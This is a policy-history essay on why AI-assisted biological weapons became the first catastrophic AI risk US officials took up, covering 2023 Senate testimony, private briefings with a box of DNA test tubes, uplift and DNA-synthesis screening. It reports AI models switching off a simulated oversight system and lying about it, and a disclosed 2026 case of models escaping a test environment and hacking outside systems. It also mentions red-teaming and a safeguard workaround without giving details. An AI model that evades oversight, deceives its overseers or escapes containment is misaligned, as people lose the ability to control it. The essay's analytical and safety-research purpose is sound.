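# Biological weapons as the first catastrophic AI risk that governments took up

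## Background: biological weapons, AI and government before 2023

The first catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) that governments took up, above all in the United States, was that it could help people make biological weapons. A biological weapon is a germ, or a poison of biological origin, that someone releases on purpose to cause disease, disability or death. During 2023, company executives, researchers and politicians began to warn that chatbots might soon enable untrained people to make such weapons. By the end of October, the White House had included biological risk in an executive order on AI.

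A much older warning was that AI systems might one day escape human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it in the early decades of computing. More than 100 experts contributed to that report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Lawmakers and officials were slower to take up the warning about losing control of AI than the one about biological weapons.

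### Basic terms

The two warnings are about misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do by using an AI system for bad ends, as when a would-be terrorist asks a chatbot why an experiment keeps failing. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers or users and resists correction. Bengio and colleagues describe a small laboratory example, in which experimenters told models to reach a goal "at all costs". The models switched off a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done.

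Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. According to Bengio and colleagues, a misaligned system would get out of control only if it could also defeat human oversight and were in a setting that gave it the chance. Loss of control can also overlap with misuse, since a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

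Officials usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. The group includes nerve gas and radioactive "dirty bombs". AI companies have adopted the category too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its safety levels partly by what a model can do in CBRN fields. Biosecurity means measures to prevent the deliberate misuse or theft of dangerous biological agents and knowledge, such as background checks on everyone with a key to the laboratory freezer. Many people also use the word for protection against natural disease, and government budgets seldom separate the two.

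Whether AI makes a biological attack more likely depends largely on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Suppose that three in twenty novices can grow a harmless bacterium with a search engine, and six in twenty can with a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift is the extra three in twenty. Researchers tend to use harmless tasks like this as stand-ins because studying the real task could breach national security law or international treaties.

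How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon also depends heavily on the role of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. For example, an experienced laboratory worker can often see that a culture is going wrong before any measurement confirms it. If making a weapon depends mainly on such skill, a chatbot that repeats textbooks adds little. However, Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can now supply some of it, for instance by giving advice over live video.

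### What governments had already built for biological threats

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, states also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them. The ban covers agents and toxins in types and quantities that no peaceful purpose can justify, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The same material may therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful elsewhere, which makes cheating hard to prove.

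Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 187 parties (UNODA, *About the Biological Weapons Convention*). But unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it has no international organisation to carry it out. A small office in Geneva, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, provides administrative support, and in 2022 the member states agreed to enlarge it from three staff to four (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2023). At the same meeting, 47 years after the treaty took effect, they set up a working group to consider, among other things, how to verify compliance. The convention established a norm and obliges each member to pass whatever national measures the ban requires, and enforcement depends mostly on those measures.

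The strictest US controls on dangerous biological agents grew out of two crimes. In 1995 authorities arrested a microbiologist who had bought three vials of a dangerous bacterium by mail under false pretences. Congress responded the next year with a law that required the health department to list dangerous agents and register the laboratories that transferred them. In October 2001 someone posted four letters containing anthrax. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* recounts. The letters went to lawmakers as well as news organisations, according to *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Within about a year Congress passed two more laws, one of which barred certain people from access to the listed agents.

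The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, controls the possession, use and transfer of 63 agents and toxins. In 2024 it had 230 registered institutions and carried out 196 inspections. Inspections may be unannounced. The FBI vets each person who works with the agents. Officials can suspend a laboratory's registration, and serious breaches can lead to fines or prosecution.

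Other US rules governed dual-use research, meaning legitimate science that someone could also use to cause harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023) described the rules in place by February 2023 as "multiple, overlapping policies". *History of Research Oversight Policies*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), gives the sequence. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to review research they funded or conducted on 15 agents and toxins if it fell into any of seven categories of experiment. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions their own duties. In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments likely to make respiratory viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The health department lifted its pause in 2017, after adopting a new review procedure.

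According to *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis 2024), every major US oversight mechanism for biological research except the Select Agent Program applies only to federally funded work. A privately funded laboratory that did not work with agents on that program's list therefore faced very little federal oversight.

Controls on synthetic DNA were looser still. Scientists order custom strands of DNA or RNA from commercial suppliers, and a small share of possible orders could help someone make a toxin or a pathogen. Synthesis screening means checking the orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. The health department published guidance on screening in 2010. It called for comments on an update in August 2020, released a draft in April 2022, and published the final version in the Federal Register in October 2023. According to ASPR's *HHS Screening Framework Guidance for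 Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, the update added advice for customers and for makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

Both versions were voluntary. The government lacks the authority to regulate the sale of most synthetic DNA and RNA, according to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most suppliers screened anyway, through an industry consortium, but some did not. After the 2023 order, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that biosecurity experts had recommended mandatory screening for decades. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money, but it is due to be revised or replaced, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

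US biodefense funding surged after the anthrax letters and again after COVID-19. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026), a critical commentary, describes how the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy spread five goals across fifteen federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the 2001 attacks, had a centre for detecting outbreaks and a separate office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The government spent $18 billion to speed up COVID-19 vaccines and set aside about $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in fiscal year 2024.

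Nabi complains that nearly all of this money serves natural outbreaks and that defense against deliberate attack gets only what is left over. If so, spending on biosecurity in the narrow sense was far below $20 billion. But the money did pay for staff, so an official who heard in 2023 that a chatbot might help a terrorist could call colleagues whose job already included biological terrorism.

### The gap where loss of control was concerned

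Nobody in government had an equivalent job for loss of control over AI. Before 2023 there was no treaty on it, no register of AI systems too dangerous to hold without permission, and no agency to inspect developers. This absence is hard to document, but it is consistent with what came later. The main federal body that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was founded only at the end of 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Nabi, specialists at Johns Hopkins University have asked Congress for at least $8 million to $10 million a year for AI safety work at the centre's parent agency, about one two-thousandth of the pandemic budget. Nabi describes the centre's work in terms of biological risk.

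Little was in place before 2023, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether there should be rules on what AI systems may access and do in sensitive settings. They also found it hard to say when a model would be dangerous enough to warrant compulsory precautions. Some experts find human extinction through loss of control of AI plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

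Governments were not ready for AI-assisted biology. The Select Agent Program controls physical samples of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the dual-use policies control experiments, so neither covered a chatbot's advice. Officials had a vocabulary for discussing biological risks, specialists and some budgets to draw on, but hardly any power over AI models.

### The years 2023 to 2026 in outline

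Much of the argument about these years depends on distinguishing attention from action. Hearings and speeches show attention, because they record what politicians heard or chose to talk about, but they take little effort. Governments act when they issue orders, pass laws or set budgets, which change what people must do or what the state pays for. The 2010 screening guidance falls between the two because it was official but not binding.

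| Date | Event | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments | Attention, to AI risk in general | CNAS |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could greatly widen the pool of people able to mount a large biological attack within two to three years | Attention | CNAS |
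| 30 October 2023 | President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included biological risk; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Action | Batalis |
| 1 November 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London, called AI-designed bioweapons a possible threat to human existence | Attention | CNAS |
| April 2024 | The White House science office issued a framework for screening synthetic DNA and RNA | Action | Batalis |
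| 5 May 2025 | President Trump signed an order on biological research under which agencies must revise or replace that framework | Action | ASPR |
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could not rule out dangerous CBRN capabilities | Company decision | Bengio and colleagues |
| 3 February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, with mixed findings on uplift | Evidence | PR Newswire |
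| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into outside systems | Incident | CNAS |
| September 2026 | The health department had still not posted a replacement for the 2024 screening framework | Action outstanding | ASPR |

The July 2026 incident, the first of its kind to become public, was a case of loss of control rather than misuse. It came three years after Amodei's testimony about biology.

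### Three questions and the evidence they need

Officials' statements from the time about what persuaded them would be better evidence of why biology came first than the order of events. Many things preceded the 2023 hearings, so their order cannot settle the question. Comparing biology with other AI risks also helps. If existing institutions were the main cause, chemical and nuclear risks from AI should have drawn similar attention, because governments had institutions for those too.

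Witness lists, published testimony, the names on studies and funders' disclosures partly show who carried the warning. Private briefings are harder to document because usually only the people in the room can describe them, and those people often have an interest in how persuasive they seem. Evidence that someone paid for a warning or passed it on doesn't establish whether the warning was correct.

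It is hard to tell whether the early focus on biology narrowed official thinking about AI risk. Researchers can track over time how much of government documents is about misuse and how much is about loss of control, or they can survey officials. Either method can reveal an imbalance but cannot easily show that biology caused it, because there is no record of what the same officials would have done had nobody mentioned biological weapons. They might have turned to loss of control sooner, or paid no attention to catastrophic AI risk at all.

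## Testimony to Congress in 2023

Witnesses raised the possibility of AI-assisted biological weapons at three Senate hearings between March and July 2023. They discussed it only briefly at the first two, but at the third, on 25 July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made it his main subject and estimated when it could happen. Alstott (2023) presented *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* to another Senate subcommittee in September, and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande gave senators a statement in December.

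### Matheny in March, Altman in May

Jason Matheny headed RAND, a non-profit research organisation that runs research centres for the US defence and homeland security departments. In *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, on 28 February, Matheny (2023) described advances in synthetic biology and in AI as two significant threats to national security. He connected the two threats eight days later, before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

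In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) listed three grave dangers for which the country was unprepared: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and "the design of advanced biological weapons". He made eight recommendations, the first seven on subjects such as cyber defense, international standards and tracking powerful computer chips. The eighth was to spend more on biosecurity and biodefense, because AI might help people design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones. None was specifically about loss of control. The closest was the seventh, which was for safeguards to stop AI systems that the government buys or develops from misbehaving because of accidents or adversaries.

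The official record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows that biology came up again during questions. The chairman, Gary Peters, asked what the Chinese government might do with AI. Matheny replied that AI tools that had solved a hard problem about the shapes of proteins could greatly help medicine, but that states with fewer taboos could also use such tools to develop new pathogens. Peters then asked how worried people should be about AI systems that find biotoxins or chemical warfare agents. Matheny again talked about China, which he said had invested in biological weapons in the past and had shown interest in weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups.

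In this exchange, Matheny had in mind a state that already had scientists and laboratories and would use AI to speed up their research. Amodei's warning in July was about people without that expertise. The two warnings require different evidence, because a trial in which novices use a chatbot provides little information about what AI does for a government weapons programme.

The other five senators who questioned the witnesses asked about children's safety online, cyberattacks, jobs, election disinformation, deepfakes and the shortage of skilled staff. Few Republicans attended. Senator Ron Johnson had announced at the start that his party would stay away because of a dispute over a witness. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, opened its story on the hearing with Peters's remarks about bias and misuse by foreign adversaries.

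Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified on 16 May to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He wanted Congress to license AI models above a threshold of ability, and Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to say which abilities he meant. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman was reluctant and answered "in the spirit of just opining". His first example was a model that can manipulate what people do or believe, and his second was "a model that could help create novel biological agents". In that answer, he did not cite any test results or say when models might have these abilities.

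Altman stressed other risks more than biology that day. CNN (2023) quoted him as naming voter manipulation and targeted disinformation among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. He also told Senator John Kennedy that a regulator could test whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, which is a test for loss of control. When a reporter asked him after the hearing for an example of "scary AI", he named an AI that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computer systems, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*.

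### Amodei's forecast

The same subcommittee met on 25 July to hear Amodei and the computer science professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arise.

- Short-term risks were present already or soon would be. They included bias, loss of privacy, copyright problems and misinformation.
- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years. By then AI systems might be so good at science and engineering that people could misuse them for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology.
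- Long-term risks would come from systems that act with more and more autonomy. They ranged from difficulty in controlling such systems to a threat to humanity as a whole.

Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, which he said presented an "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He cited a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and the study examined whether AI models could supply it. The models of mid-2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, unless someone put safeguards in place.

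Amodei based the extrapolation on a rule of thumb, writing that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips that train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the efficiency of algorithms was doubling about every year. He did not give the product, which is growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. That amounts to about 30-fold growth over two years at the slow rate and 8,000-fold growth over three years at the fast rate.

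An increase of 30 to 8,000 times is a wide range, and it describes only the resources that go into a model. Amodei had no similar formula for how many of the difficult biological steps such a model could fill in. He relied instead on the general experience that things that seem impossible for AI, such as telling a good joke, often become routine a couple of years later. Scores for several successive models on the same biological tasks would have been a much better basis for a forecast, because they would show how fast the gaps were closing. Amodei may have had such scores, but he described the study only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. His public testimony left out how many steps the researchers tried, how often the models were wrong, and how the experts judged the answers.

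The forecast also depends on how much of the difficulty of an attack comes from missing knowledge. At the hearing, Amodei called the need for rare expertise one of the things that keep people safe from attacks. His wording allows for other safeguards, such as the need for tacit knowledge.

Amodei's wording grew firmer during the day. His written forecast was of a "substantial risk" if nobody introduced safeguards. He dropped that condition when he read out his opening statement. Later, in answer to a question, he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end he told senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints on AI by then "we're going to have a really bad time". The difference in wording matters for scoring the forecast, which later researchers have tried to do. The written version is hard to refute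 because a substantial risk can exist in a year when nothing happens.

### The policy requests and the "practice" passage

Amodei told Congress that the United States should secure the supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, which thieves could steal. He also asked for mandatory safety tests of powerful new models, both during training and before release, and for money to research how to test them, since it was hard to discover everything a model could do without releasing it widely. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, oversee the process.

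None of Amodei's three recommendations was specific to biology. Unlike Matheny, he did not ask for more spending on biodefense, and he made no request about synthesis screening. Biological misuse and other national security risks would have first priority in the tests, but he wrote that they could also cover bias, privacy and the ability of autonomous systems to escape control. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, including at his own company.

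In the discussion he also warned against openly releasing ever larger models. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, change it or cut off users, but it loses that control once anyone can download the model. He thought the open models of 2023 posed relatively limited risks but that the trend was dangerous. The argument is sound but incomplete, and limits on open release would also have benefited a company that kept its models on its own servers.

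Amodei's written testimony helps explain why the requests were so broad. He said that he took the long-term risks seriously and had signed a public statement about them with the heads of other AI companies, but that the risks' "abstract and distant nature" made them hard to approach through policy. He suggested dealing first with "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". He then turned to the medium-term risks and to biology.

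This is the clearest statement from 2023 of the idea that work on biological weapons could prepare governments to handle other AI risks. The reasoning is that a government that learns to test models for biological dangers will acquire inspectors, methods and legal powers that it can later use to deal with loss of control. Amodei returned to the idea at the end of the hearing, when he called testing a "scaffolding" for many different concerns and said that a programme that started by testing for one thing could eventually test for far more.

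The passage establishes that Amodei had thought about the order in which governments should take up AI risks, and that he recommended starting with the nearer ones partly because they were easier to make policy about. It does not establish that the biological warning was a pretext. He did not name biology in that sentence, and Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger and had changed its models because of it. Someone can believe both that a threat is real and that dealing with it would be good preparation for a bigger one.

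Amodei's two reasons for the indirect approach were open to challenge, partly because of testimony at the same hearing. The first reason was that the long-term risks were far off. Yet when Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, asked about countermeasures, Amodei said that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years off but "might not be a whole lot more than that". If so, a government that practised on biology first would have little time to apply what it learned. The second reason was that the long-term risks were too abstract for policy, but Bengio and Russell had both brought specific proposals.

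### Bengio and Russell on loss of control

Bengio, of the University of Montreal, helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and later became the first-named author of the *International AI Safety Report*. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) explained how control of an AI system might fail. A person gives the system a goal. Because the system cannot reach the goal if someone turns it off, it may act to prevent that, although nobody intended it to. Careful instructions do not solve the problem because, as with a contract, no one can foresee every circumstance, and people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them. If the system is powerful enough, the first exploited loophole might cause a catastrophe.

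Biological weapons appear in Bengio's testimony too, as a means of harm that either a malicious person or an out-of-control AI might use. He gave them as an example of deliberate misuse, and noted that people without expertise had already coaxed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, into giving advice relevant to dangerous pathogens. He also asked whether anyone could be sure that a superhuman AI would be unable to design such weapons itself.

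He called for licences for developers, far more safety research, and non-profit laboratories in several countries to work on defences against "rogue" AI. He told the senators that good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100, but did not explain how he arrived at the figure. He gave a much vaguer timetable than Amodei, saying that human-level AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away.

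Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had worked for a decade on what he called the problem of control (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He asked the senators, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" The trouble starts, he said, when people give machines a fixed objective that leaves out something they care about. Social media algorithms, for instance, were meant to maximise clicks and learned to do it by manipulating users. He considered chatbots worse in one respect, because nobody knew what objectives they had absorbed from imitating people.

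His proposals were short enough to put in a bill. One was a kill switch that someone must activate if an AI system breaks into other computers or copies itself. Another was compulsory recall of any system that breaks the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Legislators could write the kill-switch rule without agreeing on whether machines will ever threaten humanity, because the rule depends on observable behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. Enforcing such a rule would be harder than writing it, as is also true of rules against biological misuse.

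Unlike professors Bengio and Russell, Amodei could point to a recent experiment, give a narrow range of dates, and say who the attackers would be and what they would do. The professors described a mechanism, supported it with examples from ordinary software, and admitted that they did not know when it would become dangerous.

### What the senators asked

Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended on 25 July, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Four of them spoke: the Democrats Blumenthal and Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. Ossoff, who had prompted Altman's remark about biological agents in May, attended but did not speak. The count below covers the risks that the four speakers mentioned and those they asked a witness about.

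| Risk | Senators who mentioned it | Senators who asked about it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons or engineered disease | Blumenthal | Blumenthal |
| Loss of control | Blumenthal | Blumenthal |
| Deception in elections, and scams | Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar | Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar |
| Privacy and rights over one's data, voice or image | Hawley, Klobuchar, Blackburn | Hawley, Klobuchar, Blackburn |
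| Jobs, working conditions and artists' income | Blumenthal, Hawley, Blackburn | Hawley, Blackburn |
| Foreign rivals and the supply of chips | Blumenthal, Hawley | Blumenthal, Hawley |
| Power of a few large companies | Hawley | Hawley |
| Harm to children | Hawley, Klobuchar, Blackburn | None |

Senators therefore heard warnings about loss of control as well as biology. Two of the three witnesses talked mainly about loss of control, and Blumenthal, the only senator who took up biology, asked slightly more about control. He asked whether the law should require "safety brakes" for AI models that might spread like a virus, and what to make of software that lets chatbots act on the internet without supervision. His one question purely about biology was whether the law should set qualifications for the people who test models. Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts for its tests, while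 another company, he understood, had basically used graduate students.

Blumenthal seldom separated the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of AI acting on its own. In his opening statement he said that "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" gripped the public, and he imagined this device making pandemic viruses, either because people had planned it or by mistake. Later he spoke of superhuman AI that could, "on its own, develop a pandemic virus" or decide to poison Washington's water supply. Amodei, by contrast, had described a person using a chatbot to make a weapon. Blumenthal also shortened the timetable from two or three years to two, or possibly less.

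The other three senators asked about neither danger. When Hawley turned to national security, he picked up Amodei's testimony on supply chains and asked what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan, which makes many of the chips. He also asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI, and whether AI companies should pay people for using their data. Klobuchar asked about faked election videos, and Blackburn asked about musicians whose work AI can imitate.

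These questions are good evidence of what senators wanted to discuss in public, but not of what had changed their minds, since most followed from what the senators were already doing. Klobuchar chaired the committee responsible for election law and had a bill on labelling AI-made political material, and Blackburn represented Tennessee, which has a large music industry. Either may have left the hearing alarmed about biological weapons without saying so. Even for Blumenthal, the transcript does not show how much difference the testimony made. He had read the witnesses' statements beforehand, and he mentioned a separate conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested its model for biological dangers.

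In his closing remarks, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), he praised the senators' bipartisan agreement that the federal government must give guidance on AI, and called for an "agile, nimble, and fast" body to do it. He did not mention weapons or runaway machines.

### The headlines

Reuters headlined its story on the hearing *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Senators of both parties did express alarm about AI, but it was Amodei who focused on biological attack. Blumenthal, a Democrat, was the only senator to mention it, and he spent his whole first round of questions on elections.

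Other outlets attributed the warning correctly but chose the same subject. The first sentence of Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) mentioned both the weapons and a warning that AI was closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence. The Washington Times (2023) led its 25 July story with the spread of bioweapons to irresponsible people and mentioned in the next sentence that Amodei also saw a long-term risk to humanity's existence. Fox News (2023) also reported Amodei's warning about biological attacks.

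Four stories are a small sample, but the reporters' choice is easy to understand. Amodei was the only company head on the panel, and his claim was new, included a date and fit in a headline. Bengio and Russell were repeating an argument that researchers had made for years.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for stricter AI rules, had other priorities and summarised the hearing quite differently. Its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), published ten days later, commended witnesses and senators for their "substantive discussion of existential risks from AI" and began its selection of quotations with Blumenthal's opening statement.

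## Private briefings and demonstrations for officials

Some officials had heard about AI and biological weapons in private before Amodei testified in July 2023. That April, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes to a meeting next door to the White House. He told the officials there that a chatbot had helped choose the contents. Anthropic, which had hired him to test its Claude models, also gave private briefings.

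### The box of test tubes

Bloomberg reported the meeting 16 months later. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, that held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. In Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), released the same day, the reporter Riley Griffin said she had heard about the box from government officials who saw it. The tubes contained synthetic DNA. The meeting took place in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, where many White House staff work.

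*Biological weapons from AI?*, a post by the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024), quotes a later passage of the article that explains where the DNA came from. Claude had suggested several pathogens and given tips on buying materials. Casagrande asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to buy the DNA for one of them. The DNA was not hard to get, but it was not infectious, and making it so would have required skilled laboratory work. Casagrande then packed the box. Anthropic had left him free to brief the government on his findings.

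The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives a different version. In it, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and the chatbot's answer accurately listed which raw materials to buy. He filled the tubes and packed the box himself, and a colleague took it to the White House meeting.

Which chatbot gave the advice matters much more than who packed the box. If it was ChatGPT, which anyone could use, officials saw what the public could obtain in the spring of 2023. Anthropic's testers, however, used a private version of Claude without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public one, according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). If the advice came from that version, officials saw what a model could do with some of its protections off. Both accounts could be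 true, for example if Esvelt checked Claude's suggestions with ChatGPT.

The two accounts agree on the main facts: the box, the tubes, the unassembled biological material, the chatbot and the White House meeting. Griffin spoke to several audience members, who had less reason than the briefers to exaggerate how impressive the briefing was. But they were recalling a meeting from the year before, and the podcast does not name them. The New York Times interviewed Esvelt about three years after the event, and he probably supplied its version.

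The story has also changed slightly in retelling. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on an internet forum, describes Casagrande walking into the White House itself. Its wording follows Bloomberg's opening too closely to count as independent confirmation.

### What officials did next

Griffin's sources told her that the box had startled them. Her reporting suggested that the first briefings were "the beginning point of a massive undertaking by government" to rethink biological risk. The podcast then covers President Biden's executive order in October 2023 and Vice President Harris's announcement of the AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. Griffin said that by August 2024 every agency was thinking about the subject, including the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and Defense.

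The briefing plausibly contributed to the order, which came six months later. But Matheny had already raised AI-designed pathogens in the Senate in March, and Altman and Amodei spoke about the danger before the order was finished. COVID-19 had also made officials more attentive to disease. Someone who vividly remembers a box of test tubes may overestimate its effect on an order that many people drafted. Minutes of the meeting, or emails or early drafts from the spring of 2023 that cited the briefing, would be much stronger evidence, but none have become public.

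### What the tubes could prove

Casagrande himself called the box a stunt. It was good evidence that a chatbot could tell someone what to buy and that a supplier would sell it. The supplier's willingness to sell reflected the market for synthetic DNA rather than AI, and Esvelt could have shown it with a shopping list from a textbook. It was still worth showing to officials, because suppliers were not required to screen orders. But suppliers that check their customers have less reason to turn away an MIT scientist than a stranger, so Esvelt's purchase does not establish that a terrorist could have bought the same things.

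The tubes also did not show that a weapon would work. Someone would have had to assemble the DNA, produce a live pathogen from it, grow enough of it and find a way to spread it. No responsible briefer could demonstrate those steps, because that would mean making the weapon, so officials had to take the hardest part of the argument on trust.

Chemjobber thought the officials had been fooled, and wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought "a raw steak or a strawberry plant". That overstates the case, because DNA chosen for its place in a particular pathogen is closer to a weapon than a strawberry plant is, which is why suppliers screen orders. But the blogger was right that the officials could not tell by looking at the tubes how much work remained. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, later made a similar point to The New York Times about viruses in general, comparing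 them to fine clocks and asking whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together.

The demonstration also lacked a comparison with a search engine, so it could not measure uplift. Griffin's host asked her what a terrorist could do with a chatbot but not with a search engine. She answered that researchers had been struck by how good the chatbot was at brainstorming. That may be a real advantage, but her answer rested on the researchers' impressions.

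Casagrande acknowledged the gap in his December 2023 statement to senators, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (Casagrande, 2023), which does not mention the box. His company, Gryphon Scientific, had been working with AI developers since February, so the officials in April had heard the results of at most three months' work. The work began with red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour or information from it. Casagrande told the senators that red-teaming alone could not establish that a chatbot was a better source than a search engine "or even a library", and he called the lack of large comparative experiments a major shortcoming.

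Raj Panjabi, a senior biosecurity official at the White House in 2023, describes a different alarm from that year in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026). Influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting. His team had agreed beforehand that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They compared figures from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found nothing unusual.

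Earlier years provided a baseline for judging influenza, as a trial against a search engine would for chatbots. Panjabi now wants similar triggers for AI. One is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgment. Another is an order for a dangerous DNA sequence that an AI system generated. He does not count a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question as a trigger. The box came closest to the second trigger, since someone had placed an order on a chatbot's advice. But according to Bloomberg, the chatbot had picked out a pathogen rather than designed a sequence, and the customer was an expert.

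### Anthropic's own briefings

In his written testimony of July 2023, Amodei said that Anthropic had recently briefed a number of people in the US government and at private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". At the hearing he mentioned only the government officials, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. He did not give their names, number or agencies. Casagrande's meeting in April may have been one of these briefings, since he was presenting work he had done for Anthropic.

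Amodei's account is weak evidence of what the officials thought, because he was describing their reactions to his own company's research while asking Congress to act on it. The officials also may not have agreed with his forecast. They could have found the results disquieting and still wanted to see them repeated, or they could have been polite to the briefer. There is much better evidence that Anthropic gave briefings, because it invited other agencies and laboratories to ask for one.

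The invitation came the day after the hearing, in a public summary of the study that Amodei had cited. Anthropic wrote that its staff and outside experts had spent more than 150 hours testing the model. They concluded that AI without safeguards could help a would-be attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some new tasks possible. They described both effects as "likely small today" but growing relatively fast. Anthropic had yet to run an experiment comparing the model with a search engine, so the conclusion about speed rested on expert judgment.

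The summary also justifies taking such findings to governments on the grounds that they are "naturally familiar" with national security. Biology was a test project for a method that Anthropic hoped to use on slower-moving risks, such as AI systems that deceive people. This fits Amodei's suggestion to the Senate that nearer risks could serve as practice for more distant ones.

In 2026 The New York Times reported that Esvelt had obtained a recipe for a new toxin from Claude. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied with the sceptics' main objection to the test tubes, that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need in order to act. The newspaper's reporters also found that they could still get ChatGPT to discuss details of the virus from the 2023 demonstration by using a standard way round its safeguards.

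### Demonstrations with the safeguards off

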